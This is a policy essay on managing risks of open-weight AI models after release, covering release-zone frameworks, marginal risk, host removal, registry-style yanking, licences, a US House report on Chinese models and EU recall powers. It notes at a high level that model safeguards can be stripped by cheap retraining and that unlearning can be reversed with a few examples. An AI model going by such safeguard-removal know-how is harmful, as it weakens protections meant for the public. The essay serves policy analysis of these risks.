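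Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn this into a procedure. The framework is a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. It sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
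- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering only an API.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release.

An open-weight model reaches these limits at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it, since that attacker can publish a version without safeguards for everyone else. The developer should therefore attack its own model before release by training it on harmful material and testing what it can then do. It should also compare the result with what existing models already offer, to measure what researchers call marginal risk.

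OpenAI did something like this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. As Zhang recounts, the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so an attacker would have gained little from one more.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 5% more effective than the best one already available. Every release would look acceptable when compared only with recent models, but after 15 of them the attacker would be about twice as effective. Bengio and colleagues make the same general point.

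Developers can also make a model safer in ways that survive its release. The most promising way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Leaving material out doesn't help when an attacker supplies the missing information, for instance by giving the model a set of scientific papers. Attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model have not been robust. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading methods.

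The weakness of this position is that someone has to know in advance which models are dangerous. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Microsoft took precautions with VibeVoice, including an audible disclaimer in every recording and a hidden watermark, but discovered the misuse only after release. Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

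According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Yet a US government agency soon afterwards rated a Z.AI model, probably this one, as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The staged release gave defenders some valuable time to prepare, but Z.AI still published the weights.

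### The value of a model nobody can switch off

Others see the permanence of open-weight models as their main advantage. Someone who builds on one doesn't have to worry about a 60-day retirement notice, an automatic upgrade or a provider that closes down. Customers of hosted models ask for guarantees like these and mostly don't get them. With open weights, a hospital can test a model once and keep that version for ten years, and a researcher can repeat an experiment with the weights that produced the original result.

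Permanence also lets users repair a model themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it on their own machines, and that communities can train it for languages the developer neglected. They cite scholars who argue that outsiders find and fix flaws sooner when a model is open. Linux is some evidence for this, since companies maintain old kernels for years after the original project stops supporting them. For a hospital in a country with unreliable internet access, or a company that can't send its records abroad, a model on its own server may be the only practical choice.

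Repairing a model's weights is much harder than repairing Linux, however. Even the original developers often can't trace a harmful behaviour to its cause, and outsiders usually lack their training data and budget. Retraining a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. Users who fix one fault in an open model may therefore introduce others without noticing.

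Whether permanence is good also depends on who gets hurt. If a company keeps an old model that sometimes writes clumsy summaries, most of the harm falls on the company, which can decide for itself whether to accept it. If criminals keep a model that imitates voices, the victims never agreed to the risk. Windows XP users who went without security fixes also put strangers at risk, but most of them wanted the fixes. The argument for permanence is therefore strong for ordinary models but weak for the few that mainly endanger people other than their users. Supporters of permanence can reply that a model similar to one of those few would have been openly released within months anyway, so releasing it makes the harm start earlier but doesn't cause all of it.

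### Acting downstream

A third group of proposals is meant to reduce how many people use the copies that survive. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer or regulator decides after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from everyone else who distributes or uses it. The available tools differ a good deal in whom they reach.

| Tool | Who can use it | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
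|---|---|---|---|
| Newer-version notice | The developer | People who visit the model's page | Programs that download the model automatically |
| Removal by a host | The website or cloud company | New and casual users, and customers of that cloud service | Anyone with a copy or another source |
| Security advisory | A developer, researcher or public agency | Organisations that track what they run | Owners of renamed or altered copies |
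| Licence clause | The developer | Companies that fear being sued | Criminals, foreign armies and users of some derivatives |
| Procurement ban | A government or large buyer | Its own departments and suppliers | Everyone else |

The mildest option is a notice on Hugging Face. If a developer names a newer version in a model's description, the website shows a link to it on the old model's page. The link helps people who are choosing a model, but it doesn't affect programs already running the old one, because they don't load the page.

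#### Removal by hosts

Besides posting a notice, hosting websites can delete a model and its known copies, which deters casual wrongdoers. Cloud companies can also stop running a model for their customers. For example, Microsoft scheduled an outside developer's image model for retirement from its catalogue on 31 July 2026.

But a ban on one website can move the models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice helps users move off a hosted model, but when a model can be downloaded, it gives them time to make copies. A host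 that wants to remove a dangerous open model should therefore coordinate with the other large hosts first, then remove it without notice.

#### What package registries do better

Programmers face a similar problem when they publish a faulty version of a software package, but package registries handle it better. On PyPI, the main registry for Python, a maintainer can "yank" a bad release. Installers then skip it and choose the next best version, unless someone requests exactly the yanked one. In that case they install it with a warning, so existing systems don't break. npm, the JavaScript registry, can show a warning whenever someone installs a deprecated version.

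Yanking doesn't affect copies already installed, and it can't stop somebody from publishing the same code under another name. For example, PyPI itself carries the unofficial backup of VibeVoice. But yanking does change the default, so people who never read announcements still get the safer version.

Hugging Face could adopt much of this. Its download software could warn users about a withdrawn model or refuse to fetch it unless they confirmed the exact version. Developers can already replace the weights on a model's page, and programs that request the model by name alone will normally fetch the new files next time. As with an alias for a hosted model, this risks suddenly changing an application's behaviour. It would also be hard to choose a substitute for a withdrawn model. Version 2.1 of a package usually does the same job as version 2.0, but a different model may need new prompts and different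 hardware.

#### Advisories and the problem of identification

Security advisories warn people about flaws in software they already have. An advisory lists the affected versions, and a scanning program checks an organisation's computers for them. This could help with models too, as long as the scanner can recognise them.

A scanner can easily recognise an exact copy of a model. M-vdBerg publishes checksums for Mage-Flow, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents, so identical files give the same code. Compressing the model or training it for another hour changes the code completely. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights and to hide a watermark in them. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort, but few companies would go to that trouble to conceal an ordinary customer-service model. Better identification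 would therefore help honest organisations find out which models they are running, though it wouldn't expose determined attackers.

#### Licences

Some licences try to make users update. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covered the first public versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". It also lets the licensor restrict use that breaks its rules, "remotely or otherwise", although a developer cannot remotely control weights stored on someone else's disk.

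The clause might still matter to a large company whose lawyers read licences. It would be hard to enforce against anyone else, because the developer would have to discover who was using an old version and show that they hadn't made a reasonable effort. Meta's licence had a firmer rule that prohibited military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Tse and colleagues add that people who upload modified models don't reliably pass on the original restrictions.

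This clause also conflicts with long-term support. A device maker that has spent months testing one version has good reason not to install the next. A licence would be easier to justify if it required updates only for serious known hazards and let users install a separate safety filter instead of updating.

### The House report on Chinese models

Procurement bans have the most political support in the United States, at least for Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which the House Select Committee on China announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They are concerned about security and American dependence on China, and want the government to act before the models become too widespread to remove.

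The chairs mainly compare the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Garbarino and Moolenaar say removing such technology "takes years" once it has spread. They expect models to be harder to trace than radio equipment, because people can download, adapt and rename them, then build them into other products.

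The investigation found good evidence that it is difficult to trace who uses an open-weight model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the original. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used, so their spending records wouldn't have revealed that use.

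Replacing a model that a company knows about looks much easier. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Six months is also the notice OpenAI promises for its main models. The chairs write that replacing a model "can take months of work". Their warning that it could take years is plausible for the whole economy, where nobody knows which models are running where, but DoorDash's experience doesn't support it for a single well-organised company.

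The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. An earlier bill in Congress, described by MeriTalk, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval. In September 2026 Congress advanced another bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

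The bill of materials is the most useful of these ideas for dealing with known hazards. A hospital that learned of a dangerous flaw in a model could check in minutes whether any of its suppliers used that model. The check would work equally well for a model from California.

The procurement ban is less precise because it depends on where a model was developed. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model and allow an American model with a serious hazard. It also wouldn't prevent the attacks that the chairs describe, because a ban on government purchases doesn't keep hackers from using a model. The chairs cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban does protect government systems from hidden faults in a model, and it could make suppliers more careful about what they install.

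Some of the chairs' evidence about dependence also supports the case for permanence. They report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Neither step would stop Airbnb from running the weights it already has on its American servers. A company that depended on a hosted Chinese model would be far worse off. Airbnb could, however, lose access to future versions, including any that fix a hazard.

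### What an EU recall order could do

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider of a hosted model could carry out any of these measures by switching off some or all access, but for an open-weight model the three would differ greatly in their effects.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models, but the definitions suggest what the terms would mean for models. Withdrawal aims to stop further distribution. A developer could comply by deleting its own pages, ending its API service and asking hosts to remove copies. Recall aims to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. The developer could publish a warning, contact any users it knew of and offer a repaired version, but it couldn't disable copies on other people's computers. Since the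 definition covers measures "aiming to achieve" that result, the Commission would probably have to accept a serious effort, and a fine for failing to disable those copies would be hard to defend in court.

An order to the original developer might also not cover modified versions of the model. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission might therefore need a separate order for each version. It could start with the most popular ones, but it would have trouble finding the rest. National authorities have their own powers over AI systems that present a risk, and could use them against European businesses that built products on the model.

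A developer outside Europe could ignore the order. Fines matter less to a developer that gives its weights away and has no revenue or assets in Europe than to a company that could lose European customers. If it did ignore the order, the Commission would depend on hosts and cloud companies, and it isn't clear that Article 93 lets the Commission give them orders, because the article is about providers of models.

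The Commission would have much more influence if it acted before the weights were public. When a developer offers a model through an API first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the model may be on the European market for a few weeks before anyone outside the company can copy it. An order restricting the model during those weeks could prevent the release of the weights. However, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model far faster than its usual sequence of document requests and talks allows, and developers could avoid the scrutiny by publishing the weights on the first day.
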